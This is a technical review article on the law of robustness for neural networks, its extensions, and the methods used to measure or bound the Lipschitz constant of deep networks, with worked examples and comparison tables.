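Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so the third step approximates it with a finite one. Bubeck and Sellke lay a grid over the parameters, fine enough that every network is close to one on the grid. If each of the p parameters can take M values, the grid contains N = Mᵖ networks, so log N = p log M. Substituting this for log N and ignoring the factor of log M gives √(nd/p).

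For an approximate fit, any function whose training error is ε below the noise level must correlate with the noise. If zᵢ is the difference between a label and its mean given the input, the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ must be at least ε/4. The three steps then apply to that average instead of to an exact fit.

The law would fail if it bounded the average slope instead of the Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can interpolate the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, much as the narrow spikes do in the counterexample to the theorem of Munn and colleagues.

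### How far the law extends

A simple construction shows that about nd parameters are also enough. It places a smooth bump at each training point, whose height is the label and which falls to zero by distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere lie about √2 apart, so no bump affects the value at another training point, and L stays of order 1. Storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. Projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions first extends the trade-off to smaller p, so nobody can improve the law in general by more than logarithmic factors.

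This smooth function is useless for prediction because a new input also lies about √2 from every training point, and all the bumps are zero at that distance. Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but they don't guarantee that it will generalise.

The limit on the size of the parameters is also necessary. Without it, a single parameter can index a list of all the functions one might want, which makes the parameter count meaningless. Bubeck and Sellke use this idea to construct a three-layer network that violates the law. For two-layer networks with ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation, *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor. Such a network with m hidden units has about md parameters, so the bound becomes √(n/m), and a robust fit needs about one unit for each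 example. The proof uses the kinks in the function rather than the weights. The slope jumps where a hidden unit switches on, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a jump larger than 2L. This limits each unit's effective size, however large the original weights were.

Weaker assumptions about the inputs give weaker laws. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution on a bounded region, but its parameter-dependent bound is only √(n/p), without the factor of √d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) assumes that smooth functions of the inputs have exponential rather than Gaussian tails. The full law then holds only while p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For larger models the bound falls to roughly n√d/p, so a robust fit may need only about n√d parameters. Peter constructs inputs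 for which the full law does fail when the model is extremely large. The law therefore depends most on the exact form of isoperimetry when networks are most overparameterised.

### A law for classifiers

A classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the Lipschitz constant of its score function changes when the scores are rescaled. Von Berg and colleagues therefore state their law in terms of class stability S(f), which is the average input margin.

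Their first theorem covers two classes, bounded inputs that satisfy c-isoperimetry, and a finite class F of classifiers, with log|F| at least n. If every classifier in F has class stability above S, the Rademacher complexity of F, which measures how well F can fit random labels, is at most

K · max{ 1/√n, (√c/S) · √(log|F|/(nd)), 2 exp(−dS²/(8c)) }

for some unspecified constant K. This form also needs mild regularity conditions on the input space and the decision regions. Without them, von Berg and colleagues prove a bound whose middle term is larger by a factor of √(log|F|/n).

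Von Berg and colleagues' proof replaces the classifier's jump at the boundary with a score that rises linearly from −1 to 1 across the strip within S/2 of the boundary. The score is computed from the signed distance to the boundary, which changes by at most one unit for each unit moved, so the score has Lipschitz constant 2/S. Bubeck and Sellke's argument therefore applies to it, with log|F| in place of the parameter count. The score differs from the classifier only inside the strip. Under isoperimetry, few inputs lie there, because the distance to the boundary is a Lipschitz function and rarely falls far below its average. The exponential term accounts for those few inputs.

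The law of robustness follows as a corollary. Let R* be the lowest test error of any classifier in F, and assume that R* is at least ε and that n is large enough. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with training error at most R* − ε has

S(f) < max{ (3K/ε) · √(c·log|F|/(nd)), √((8c/d) · log(6K/ε)) }.

For an interpolating classifier, the requirement is that R* ≥ ε, meaning that every classifier in the class errs on at least a fraction ε of new inputs, either because the labels are noisy or because the class contains nothing better. If log|F| is about n, stability is at most of order 1/√d. Stability of order 1 requires log|F| of order nd.

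For a single isoperimetric distribution, the corollary mainly rules out classifiers that are almost constant. Isoperimetry makes the signed distance to the boundary concentrate around its mean, so if S is much larger than √(c/d), almost all inputs lie on the same side. A classifier with S = 10√(c/d) must make the same prediction for at least 98% of inputs, and the ceiling in the corollary is already several times √(c/d). The law is more interesting for mixtures, to which von Berg and colleagues say their results extend, because a classifier can be stable and still useful if it predicts a different class on each component.

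Von Berg and colleagues also take their theorem to explain why overparameterised models can generalise if they are stable enough. However, the middle term of the bound is small only if S is much larger than √(log|F|/(nd)), and S cannot exceed the diameter of the data unless the classifier always predicts the same class. When log|F| is much larger than nd, the bound is therefore vacuous however stable the classifiers are. The theorem could help explain why models with between n and nd parameters predict well, but not why test error continues to fall in larger ones.

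### From finite classes to networks with real-valued weights

With real-valued weights, the grid argument works only if networks with similar weights make similar predictions. Von Berg and colleagues use the scores g(x) = w·tanh(x), with w between −1 and 1, to show that high class stability does not ensure this. The scores for w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 differ by at most 0.002, but they have opposite signs at every x except 0. Both classifiers have their only boundary at 0, so they are as stable as any other classifier in the family. A grid point close to w may therefore represent the opposite classifier.

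The scores must stay away from zero, which is a condition on the output margin. Let S* be a lower limit on the average of |g(x)|, and L an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, for every score function in the class. Scores lie between −1 and 1, the parameters lie in a set of diameter W, and moving them by a distance r changes the score by at most Jr at any input. If p is at least n, then for any grid spacing η the Rademacher complexity is at most

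K · max{ 1/√n, (L/S*) · √(p/(nd)) · √(c·log(1 + 60WJ/η)), 2 exp(−dS*²/(8cL²)), Jη/S* }.

The ratio L/S* is an upper bound on steepness divided by a lower bound on the average output margin, and it replaces the 1/S from the theorem for finite classes. The last term is the error due to the grid. A finer grid reduces this error and increases only the logarithm.

The matching law limits normalised co-stability, the average output margin divided by L. An interpolating network whose class has R* ≥ ε must satisfy

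S*(g)/L(g) < max{ (3K/ε) · √(p/(nd)) · √(c·log(1 + 60WJ/η)), √((8c/d) · log(6K/ε)) },

where S*(g) and L(g) are the network's own average margin and Lipschitz constant.

Von Berg and colleagues' corollary is false as stated, because it allows every η > 0 and sets no lower limit on the average margin. One parameter could index an infinite sequence of score functions, each scaled to half the size of the one before. Scaling changes neither the predictions nor the ratio, and the scores shrink fast enough to keep J small. Such a class could therefore fit any labels with a high ratio and very few effective parameters. The corollary needs the theorem's lower limit S* and a spacing η of at most about εS*/(KJ). S* can be very small, because it then enters only through the logarithm.

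This law does not limit class stability itself, which can exceed the ratio, but the finite theorem does. That theorem applies to any network stored on a computer. With p weights of 32 bits each, there are at most 2³²ᵖ different networks, so log|F| is at most about 22p.

### What the law implies for a network trained on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 pixel values each, so nd is about 154 million. A fully connected network with eight hidden layers of width 2,048 has about 36 million parameters, which is more than 700 per training image but 23% of nd. The table gives √(nd/p), the law's lower bound on L without its constants and logarithms, for four widths. The last column replaces d with 26, an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension.

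| Width | Parameters | √(nd/p), d = 3,072 | √(nd/p), d = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.2 million | 11.1 | 1.0 |
| 512 | 3.4 million | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| 1,024 | 10.5 million | 3.8 | 0.35 |
| 2,048 | 35.7 million | 2.1 | 0.19 |

It would be wrong to conclude that the widest network must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 2.1. Peter's version of the law has explicit constants, and for two-class labels of ±1 its lower bound is

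L ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)), where Q is at least p·log 48.

With the most favourable values, ε = 1 and c = 1, the bound for this network is about 0.002. But any function that equals +1 and −1 at two points √2 apart already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. The bound would exceed 1.4 only for models with fewer than about 75 parameters, which could not fit 50,000 random labels. The constants could probably be much better, but as it stands the law gives no useful bound on this network's steepness. It does predict that from width 256 to width 2,048, the smallest possible L falls by a factor of about 5 and the greatest possible stability rises by the same factor. Von Berg and colleagues did find that stability rose with width in the networks they trained.

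The relevant dimension may also be far below 3,072. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used distances between neighbouring images to estimate how many variables describe a data set. Their estimates for CIFAR-10 range from 13 to 26, depending on the number of neighbours used. With those values, nd is between 0.65 and 1.3 million, and the widest network has at least 27 times as many parameters as the law requires. Intrinsic dimension may not be the right replacement for d, though. Bubeck and Sellke note that, for isoperimetry, data on a sphere of radius r behave as if their dimension were d/r², so a radius of 0.1 would turn 26 dimensions into 2,600.

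With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the sample-size condition for von Berg and colleagues' law also requires the irreducible error ε to be above 2.9%. If any network in the class classifies more than 97.1% of new images correctly, the law doesn't apply to an interpolating network from that class. Pope and colleagues list a best accuracy of 99.37% on CIFAR-10 in 2021. Fully connected networks do much worse, so they may satisfy the condition even without noisy labels, simply because no network in the class is accurate enough to violate it.

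Bubeck and Sellke made a similar comparison, which they call highly speculative, for handwritten digits. In earlier experiments on MNIST, accuracy under adversarial perturbations (small changes to an image chosen to cause errors) rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law suggests that between 1 and 10 million parameters are needed. This is closer than 60,000, or one parameter per image, but the tenfold range for the dimension makes the comparison a weak test of the law.

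### Why enough parameters may not be sufficient

The law rules out robust networks that are too small, but it does not imply that a larger network is robust, or that training will find a robust one if it exists. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied which solutions gradient descent reaches in two simplified models, and found that overparameterisation was enough for robustness in one but not in the other.

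They define a model's sensitivity as the length of a new test input multiplied by the length of the output's gradient at that input. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the numbers of examples, dimensions and parameters grow.

Robustness fails for the random features model, a two-layer network that keeps its first layer at random initial values and trains only the output weights. Suppose the labels are noisy, there are far more hidden units than training examples (n) or input dimensions (d), and n is small compared with d^(3/2). If the activation function's average slope over standard Gaussian inputs is not zero, sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however many units the network has. The law of Bubeck and Sellke would allow a robust fit at that size, but gradient descent does not find one. The proof first shows that when the network fits the noise, its sensitivity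 grows with the size of a matrix that links the test input to the training examples. That matrix is large when the average slope is not zero. When n exceeds d, the resulting sensitivity is of order d/√n, which is at least n^(1/6) because n is small compared with d^(3/2).

The neural tangent kernel model, which replaces a network with its linear approximation around the initial weights, succeeds. If the activation is even, such as t², and the number of hidden units is roughly between the number of examples n and the input dimension d, sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, where p is the number of parameters. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent from a suitably scaled starting point behaves similarly.

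Bombari and colleagues tested both models on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they added units to the random-features model, its sensitivity levelled off with the tanh activation but kept falling with t². In the tangent-kernel model on synthetic data, sensitivity with tanh levelled off at about ten times its value with t². Whether extra parameters helped therefore depended on the activation, which the law does not take into account.

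Bombari and colleagues describe their tangent-kernel result as matching the lower bound of Bubeck and Sellke, but only the rates match. The lower bound applies to the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere, while the tangent-kernel result concerns sensitivity, the slope at a typical new input, which can be very small in an interpolating function. The result therefore shows that enough parameters can give robustness at typical inputs, but it does not establish that they can give a small Lipschitz constant.

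### Robust training and robust test error

The law links training error to smoothness and does not mention test error under perturbation. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the three a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address it with the robust loss, which is the largest squared error within distance ρ of an input. If a function with Lipschitz constant L fits the training data below the noise level by ε, its robust loss on new data exceeds its robust training loss by at least

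ε − 2Lρ√(σ² − ε) − L²ρ².

A smooth fit to noisy data therefore looks more robust on the training set than it is on new data. When Lρ is small, robust training loss is only slightly above ordinary training loss, while robust test loss is at least σ².

More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on L for inputs from any bounded region. Over the whole class of smooth functions, the bound is of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu, Huang and Zhang found without perturbations. This grows extremely slowly with n when d is large. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004 with d = 3,072 and 1.5 with d = 26. The bounds do not depend on the number of parameters, so they cannot show whether a larger network would be more robust.

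When they restrict the class to functions with small robust loss, their bound depends on ρ. A larger ρ weakens the bound but does not change how steep the function has to be. Their condition concerns the fit to unperturbed training data, so the stronger bound for ρ = 0 applies to the same functions. Their conclusion that the order of L changes at this local scale therefore does not follow.

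## How the Lipschitz constant of a deep network is measured, and how far off the measurements are

The bounds and laws above depend on the Lipschitz constant L, but nobody knows its exact value for a large trained network. Researchers instead use upper bounds, lower bounds, and estimates that are neither. For the same network, these can differ by a factor of three or by 40 orders of magnitude, so a reported Lipschitz constant is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

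### Why exact computation is hard

A ReLU unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. Each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a region of inputs where the network is linear and its Jacobian is constant, and L is the largest Jacobian norm over all these regions. A network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, so checking them all is impractical beyond a few dozen units.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing L is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer. They construct a network whose gradient is (h₁·σ, …, hₙ·σ), where σ is a vector of zeros and ones recording which hidden units are on, and the vectors hᵢ come from the network's weights. Every pattern σ occurs at some input, so L² is the largest value of Σ(hᵢ·σ)² over all patterns. Finding this maximum is a known NP-hard problem, and a fast method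 for computing L would solve it.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020) conclude in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the constant over a region with a useful guarantee of accuracy. These are worst-case results, so a method may still do well on the networks that people train in practice.

A very small network is enough to show how the methods go wrong:

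f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

The function f(x) = min(max(x, 0), 1) is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 after that, so its Lipschitz constant L is 1. Its outputs all lie between 0 and 1, and it leaves numbers in that range unchanged. Applying f ten times therefore gives the same function as applying it once, so a deep network made of ten copies of f also has L = 1.

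### The product bound

The first layer of f has weights (1, 1) and the second has weights (1, −1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant of f is 2. Composing ten copies of f gives the same function but raises the bound to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The product is exact only if each layer's most stretched output lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In f, the first layer changes both hidden inputs equally, while the second depends only on the difference between the two hidden outputs. Scaman and Virmaux calculate the error for an idealised network in which each layer stretches one random direction far more than any other. The product bound is then too high by a factor of at least π per activation layer, or about 100 in total for five linear layers.

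The error can be much larger in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on a function of two variables, where a grid search over the inputs can get close to the true L. The product bound was 5 times the grid value with four layers and 1,100 times with ten. For AlexNet, the product bound was 36 million, which they thought was probably well above the true constant.

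The product bound is attractive because it takes little compute, requiring only one spectral norm per layer. Power iteration finds that norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector converges to the direction the matrix stretches most. Stopping too early makes the norm slightly too small, so the computed "upper bound" can fall below L. The product bound also extends to other architectures. For example, a residual layer that adds g(x) to its input x contributes a factor of at most one plus the Lipschitz constant of g.

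Luo and colleagues give the exact Lipschitz constant as ¼ for the sigmoid activation and ½ for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Earlier papers had given both as 1. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using ¼ instead of 1 lowers the product bound by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Scaman and Virmaux also proposed a refinement, SeqLip, which accounts for the activation layer between each pair of weight matrices by searching for the on/off pattern that gives the steepest combined slope. It reduced the estimate for AlexNet from 36 million to 5.5 million. In large networks, however, the search is approximate and may miss the steepest pattern, in which case the result may not be an upper bound.

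### Semidefinite programming

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduces LipSDP, a method that gives tighter bounds. It replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function always satisfies. For example, if the input to a ReLU changes by d, its output changes by some a between 0 and d, so a(d − a) ≥ 0. LipSDP then looks for the weighted sum of these inequalities that proves the smallest bound on L. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and standard software can solve it if the matrix is not too large.

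For f, a change of d in x changes the inputs of both hidden units by d. If their outputs change by a and b, then f changes by a − b. LipSDP in effect finds the identity

d² − (a − b)² = 2a(d − a) + 2b(d − b) + (d − a − b)².

No term on the right can be negative, so |a − b| ≤ |d| and L is at most 1, which is exact.

LipSDP can be less accurate than this. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) returns x, so L = 1, but both LipSDP and the product bound give 2. The inequalities allow both hidden units to be on at once, although no input turns both on.

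Fazlyab and colleagues describe three variants. LipSDP-Neuron uses one weight for each hidden unit, and the faster LipSDP-Layer uses one for each layer. LipSDP-Network adds constraints on pairs of units and was meant to be the most accurate, but those constraints are false because they require the outputs of two units to change by equal amounts whenever their inputs do, even if one unit is on and the other off. In f the two inputs always change equally, so the constraint would make a equal to b and f constant. LipSDP-Network therefore gives an upper bound of 0 for f, whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

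Fazlyab and colleagues also report that their bounds almost equal the true constant, L, for networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST. They infer this by comparing the bounds with the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on L. That norm is a lower bound if some region of inputs activates every hidden unit, but otherwise it can exceed L. For relu(x) − relu(−x), it is 2, twice the true value. Their bounds were tighter than the alternatives they tested, but the comparison doesn't show how close those bounds were to L.

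The main obstacle is computing time. On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Deep networks can be handled by bounding a few layers at a time and multiplying the results, but this reintroduces some of the product bound's error.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, split the large matrix condition exactly into a chain of smaller ones, each the size of a single layer. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program at each layer in turn, while ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula instead. With 80 units per layer and a limit of 15 minutes, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, but both new algorithms still worked. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 units, whereas ECLipsE exceeded 30 minutes once the width reached 300.

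The formula loses accuracy. ECLipsE-Fast gives √2 instead of 1 for one copy of f, and 32 for ten copies. That is far better than 1,024, but the bound still grows exponentially with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani tested only fully connected networks, some randomly generated and four small ones trained on MNIST. The method requires convolutional layers to be rewritten as very large fully connected layers, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave residual networks to future work.

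Some faster methods have other problems. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) speeds up LipSDP by using the many zeros in its matrix, and adds a setting that can be raised for more accuracy. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, only the lowest setting gives a valid bound. They also tested LipDiff, which runs on graphics processors, and for networks with 50 layers it returned values 10,000 to a million times the product bound.

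### Exact computation within a region

Jordan and Dimakis compute the local constant exactly by mixed-integer programming. Each hidden unit gets a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and linear constraints connect these variables to the inputs and derivatives. The solver can discard whole groups of on/off patterns once it proves that none contains the maximum. The worst-case time is still exponential, but solvers are usually much faster than that. The method works with linear measures of distance, such as the largest change in any one pixel, instead of ordinary straight-line distance.

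*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method between exact computation and LipSDP. It computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant near a chosen input, then applies a test that can confirm the bound is exact. The computation becomes intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first replaces the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near that input.

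Local Lipschitz constants are well suited to estimating input margins, but they must be computed separately for each input, and a data set may contain 50,000 inputs.

Most methods in Luo and colleagues' 2026 survey are still of these kinds. The survey covers convex relaxations such as LipSDP, relaxed integer programs, methods like SeqLip that track how the layers' main directions line up, and methods that pass derivative bounds from layer to layer.

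### Sampling the Jacobian

For large networks, most researchers use the sampled maximum of the Jacobian norm. This never exceeds the true Lipschitz constant, but it can fall arbitrarily far below it. For example, sampling f only at x = −1 and x = 2 gives 0, because f is flat around both points.

One could also divide the change in output by the distance between inputs for every pair, and take the largest ratio. This gives a lower bound too, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, and the bound tends to be looser. In a small network that Khromov and Singh tested after 50,000 epochs of training, the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4, while the largest ratio between pairs was 8.8.

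Searching for steep points should work better than relying on the data to include them. Luo and colleagues suggest following the gradient of the Jacobian norm uphill, which requires a network that can be differentiated twice. In a ReLU network the Jacobian norm is constant within each linear region, so there is no gradient to follow. Scaman and Virmaux instead used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. This still gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

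Some studies report the root-mean-square Jacobian norm, which is the square root of the average squared norm. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so this is not an upper bound on L. If x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, the slope of f is 1 for a third of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and the root mean square is √(1/3), or about 0.58. An average depends less than a maximum on which inputs are sampled, but it can fall while the steepest slope rises. With several outputs it may also be too high, because many authors average the Frobenius norm, which can exceed the spectral norm by up to a factor of √K for K classes.

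Weng and colleagues introduced CLEVER in 2018, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, to correct for the steep points that a sample misses. The method draws many batches of random points near an input, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues note that the method scales well but does not guarantee an upper bound.

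In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, published the same year, Ian Goodfellow objected that an estimate of a bound can't serve as a bound. A network with gradient masking has tiny gradients at typical points, even though small changes to the input can alter its prediction. For example, a network that first rounds every pixel to a whole number has zero gradient almost everywhere. Every batch maximum would be zero, and CLEVER's estimate would imply that no change to the input could alter the prediction. Fitting a distribution to the maxima helps only if the sampled gradients carry some information about the steep region.

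The table shows what each method gives for f. For exact computation, the region is assumed to include the interval from 0 to 1.

| Method | Possible error | One copy | Ten copies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | Too high | 2 | 1,024 | One spectral norm per layer |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Too high | 1.41 | 32 | Grows as depth × width³ |
| ECLipsE | Too high | 1 | 1 | Grows as depth × width⁴ |
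| LipSDP-Neuron | Too high | 1 | 1 | Grows as depth⁴ × width⁴ |
| Exact local computation | None within the region | 1 | 1 | Exponential in the worst case |
| Sampled maximum at −1 and 2 | Too low | 0 | 0 | One Jacobian per input |
| Root mean square over −1 to 2 | Too low, for a single output | 0.58 | 0.58 | One Jacobian per input |

### How far the sampled maximum falls short

Khromov and Singh argue that the sampled maximum is a much more accurate estimate than the product bound. They want to estimate an "effective" constant, the largest Jacobian norm on or near the data distribution, rather than L over every possible input. This is reasonable because a classifier only needs to behave well on inputs that can occur. However, a theorem that requires the global constant doesn't automatically hold for the effective one.

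In their clearest check, they drew 45 training points from three overlapping clouds in the plane and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified every point correctly.

| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Sampled maximum on the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Largest Jacobian norm on a grid of 1 million points | 144.2 |
| Product bound | 389.1 |

The sampled maximum was only 6% below the grid value, while the product bound was 2.7 times as large. A grid over an area twice as wide and twice as high gave the same maximum. Khromov and Singh explain that the function is steepest near the decision boundary, and that the training points lie close to it.

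In two dimensions, a grid of a million points is unlikely to miss a steep region. Images have too many dimensions for this check. Even with two grid points per pixel value, a grid over CIFAR-10's 3,072 values would need about 10⁹²⁵ points. The explanation may not carry over to images either, because it relies on training points being close to the boundary. Training points are far from the boundary in a network with a large input margin, so the sampled maximum may be least reliable for the networks that should generalise well according to the margin explanation.

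For ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The product bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, which makes it useless as an estimate. The size of the gap doesn't show that the lower bound is accurate, because the product bound would still be about 37 orders of magnitude too high if the true constant were a thousand times that sampled maximum.

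Khromov and Singh therefore looked for points between the training images where the network is steeper. Using ResNet18, a smaller network, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms at these blends were higher than those for ImageNet as a whole, but less than twice as high. In an earlier test on MNIST1D, a small data set of 40-number signals, they computed the maximum norm over the training points, the test set and a million blends. It was much closer to the maximum over the training points alone than to the product bound.

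They also tried adversarial perturbations on six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Moving each training image by a distance of up to 0.5 changed the sampled maximum by at most 6%, and lowered it in three of the networks. Adding random noise to MNIST1D inputs also made little difference.

All these checks rely on samples, so they can show that the lower bound is too low but not that it is nearly right. They are also fairly weak searches. Averaging two training images only tests a point between them, and adversarial attacks are generally designed to raise the loss, not the Jacobian norm. Random points easily miss small regions. If a steep region fills a millionth of the space, a million random points will all miss it 37% of the time.

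Scaman and Virmaux's measurements suggest larger errors. On their two-variable problem, the maximum steepness over 15,000 data points was 5% to 41% below the grid value. For convolutional networks trained on MNIST, simulated annealing found points where the network was up to 2.8 times as steep as at any point in the data.

| Network | Product bound | Maximum over the data | Best value from a search |
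|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers | 33 | 4.4 | 6.6 (grid) |
| Two inputs, 5 layers | 134 | 6.8 | 7.1 (grid) |
| Two inputs, 7 layers | 295 | 5.4 | 6.5 (grid) |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 10.0 | 17.1 (grid) |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 12.6 | 25.5 (annealing) |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 790 | 16.8 | 22.2 (annealing) |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 12,141 | 31.2 | 43.6 (annealing) |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 38.3 | 107.8 (annealing) |

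The annealing values are probably too low as well. On the two-variable problem with ten layers, annealing found a slope of 5.8, while the grid found 17.1. Some of the steep points may be far from any real image. Any such points show that the sampled maximum underestimates L, but not that it underestimates the effective constant.

The error in these measurements varies between networks, so it can change their order. On MNIST, the maximum over the data ranks the four-layer network as smoother than the five-layer one, but annealing found a steeper point in the four-layer network than in the five-layer one. Both methods give lower bounds, so neither ranking is certain. Differences of less than about a factor of three in the sampled maximum are therefore weak evidence about L. A much larger change as networks grow is harder to attribute to sampling error, unless that error changes systematically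 with size.

A tight upper bound would show more about the accuracy of the sampled maximum than further sampling could. If LipSDP gave a value just above the sampled maximum, both would be close to the true Lipschitz constant, which lies between them. Khromov and Singh leave comparisons with tighter upper bounds to future work. For fully connected networks of moderate width, such as the one in their toy problem, ECLipsE-Fast can calculate an upper bound with little computation, but that bound may be too loose to show whether the sampled maximum is accurate.

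### Subsampling and cost

The Jacobian of an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 rows, one for each class, and 150,528 columns, one for each pixel value, so it contains about 150 million numbers. Each of the about 1.2 million training images needs its own Jacobian. Khromov and Singh estimate that evaluating the sampled maximum once on the full training set takes almost as much computation as training the network.

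They therefore used 200,000 images for ResNet50 and 50,000 for a vision transformer. To estimate the error, they calculated the norms for all of ImageNet with ResNet18 and then drew 1,000 random subsets of each size.

| Images in the subset | Average sampled maximum | Shortfall from the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 16% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 11% |
| 300,000 | 257.0 | 8% |
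| 400,000 | 262.2 | 6% |

Each doubling of the subset reduced the shortfall by about five percentage points. The shortfall is measured against the maximum over the whole training set, not against L, so it has to reach zero when the subset contains every image, and its decline does not show convergence. Since the maximum is still rising at 400,000 images, a training set twice as large might well have given a higher value.

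The maximum also varies with the choice of subset, with a standard deviation of 24, or 11% of the average, across subsets of 50,000 images. Using the same images for every checkpoint or network, as Khromov and Singh did for ResNet50, removes part of this variation. Comparing a maximum over 50,000 images with one over 200,000 would introduce a difference unrelated to the networks.

### Norms, units and outputs

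The Lipschitz constant also depends on how distance is measured. For the score 3x₁ + 4x₂, it is 5 with ordinary straight-line distance. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, both coordinates can change by 1 at once, and the constant is 7. If distance means the sum of the absolute changes, the score changes most when only x₂ changes, and the constant is 4.

Fazlyab and colleagues give a conversion between such norms. For inputs with d coordinates, measuring input changes by the largest change in any coordinate instead of by straight-line distance can multiply the constant by up to √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. Jordan and Dimakis's exact values therefore can't be compared directly with the product of spectral norms.

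Preprocessing also rescales the distances between inputs. Khromov and Singh divide the pixel values for their ImageNet networks by about 0.225, so the Lipschitz constants are about 4.4 times as large with respect to the original pixels.

A measured Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of the output and on whether the study used the logits (the raw class scores) or the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Softmax has Lipschitz constant ½, so applying it at least halves any upper bound. In Khromov and Singh's experiments, it greatly reduced the sampled maximum.

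Softmax never changes which class has the highest score, so this reduction does not mean that the classifier has become more stable. Softmax flattens the output wherever the network is confident. For example, a two-class network with the score 30x assigns the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−30x)). The slope of this probability is 7.5 at the boundary, x = 0, but about 3 × 10⁻¹² at the training points x = −1 and x = 1. An interpolating network is usually confident on its training set, so measuring the slope of its probabilities only at the training points can give a value far below the maximum.

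The training loss can also affect the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh found slightly lower constants with squared error than with cross-entropy. They suggest this is because squared error pulls the outputs towards fixed targets of 0 and 1, while cross-entropy leaves the logits free to grow.

### Why self-attention has no global constant

For transformers, the usual upper bound is infinite. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

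Self-attention replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements. In the simplest case, the elements are single numbers x₁, …, x_N, and the weight of xⱼ in the new value of xᵢ is proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a comes from the trained weights. When xᵢ = 0, all the weights are equal and the new value is the plain average. A slight increase in xᵢ then shifts weight towards the large elements (if a is positive), and this shift has more effect when the elements are further apart. The derivative of the new value with respect to xᵢ is

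a × (variance of the elements) + 1/N.

With a = 1, the derivative for the first element is 67 for the sequence 0, 10, −10 and 6,667 for 0, 100, −100. The derivative has no upper limit because the variance has none.

Restricting the inputs to a bounded region makes the constant finite, but the constant then depends on the region. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reviews several such bounds and notes that they grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction matters little in practice, because a transformer only receives inputs from a finite set. The restriction is enough for a theorem that only needs the constant to be finite, but the constant may still be large.

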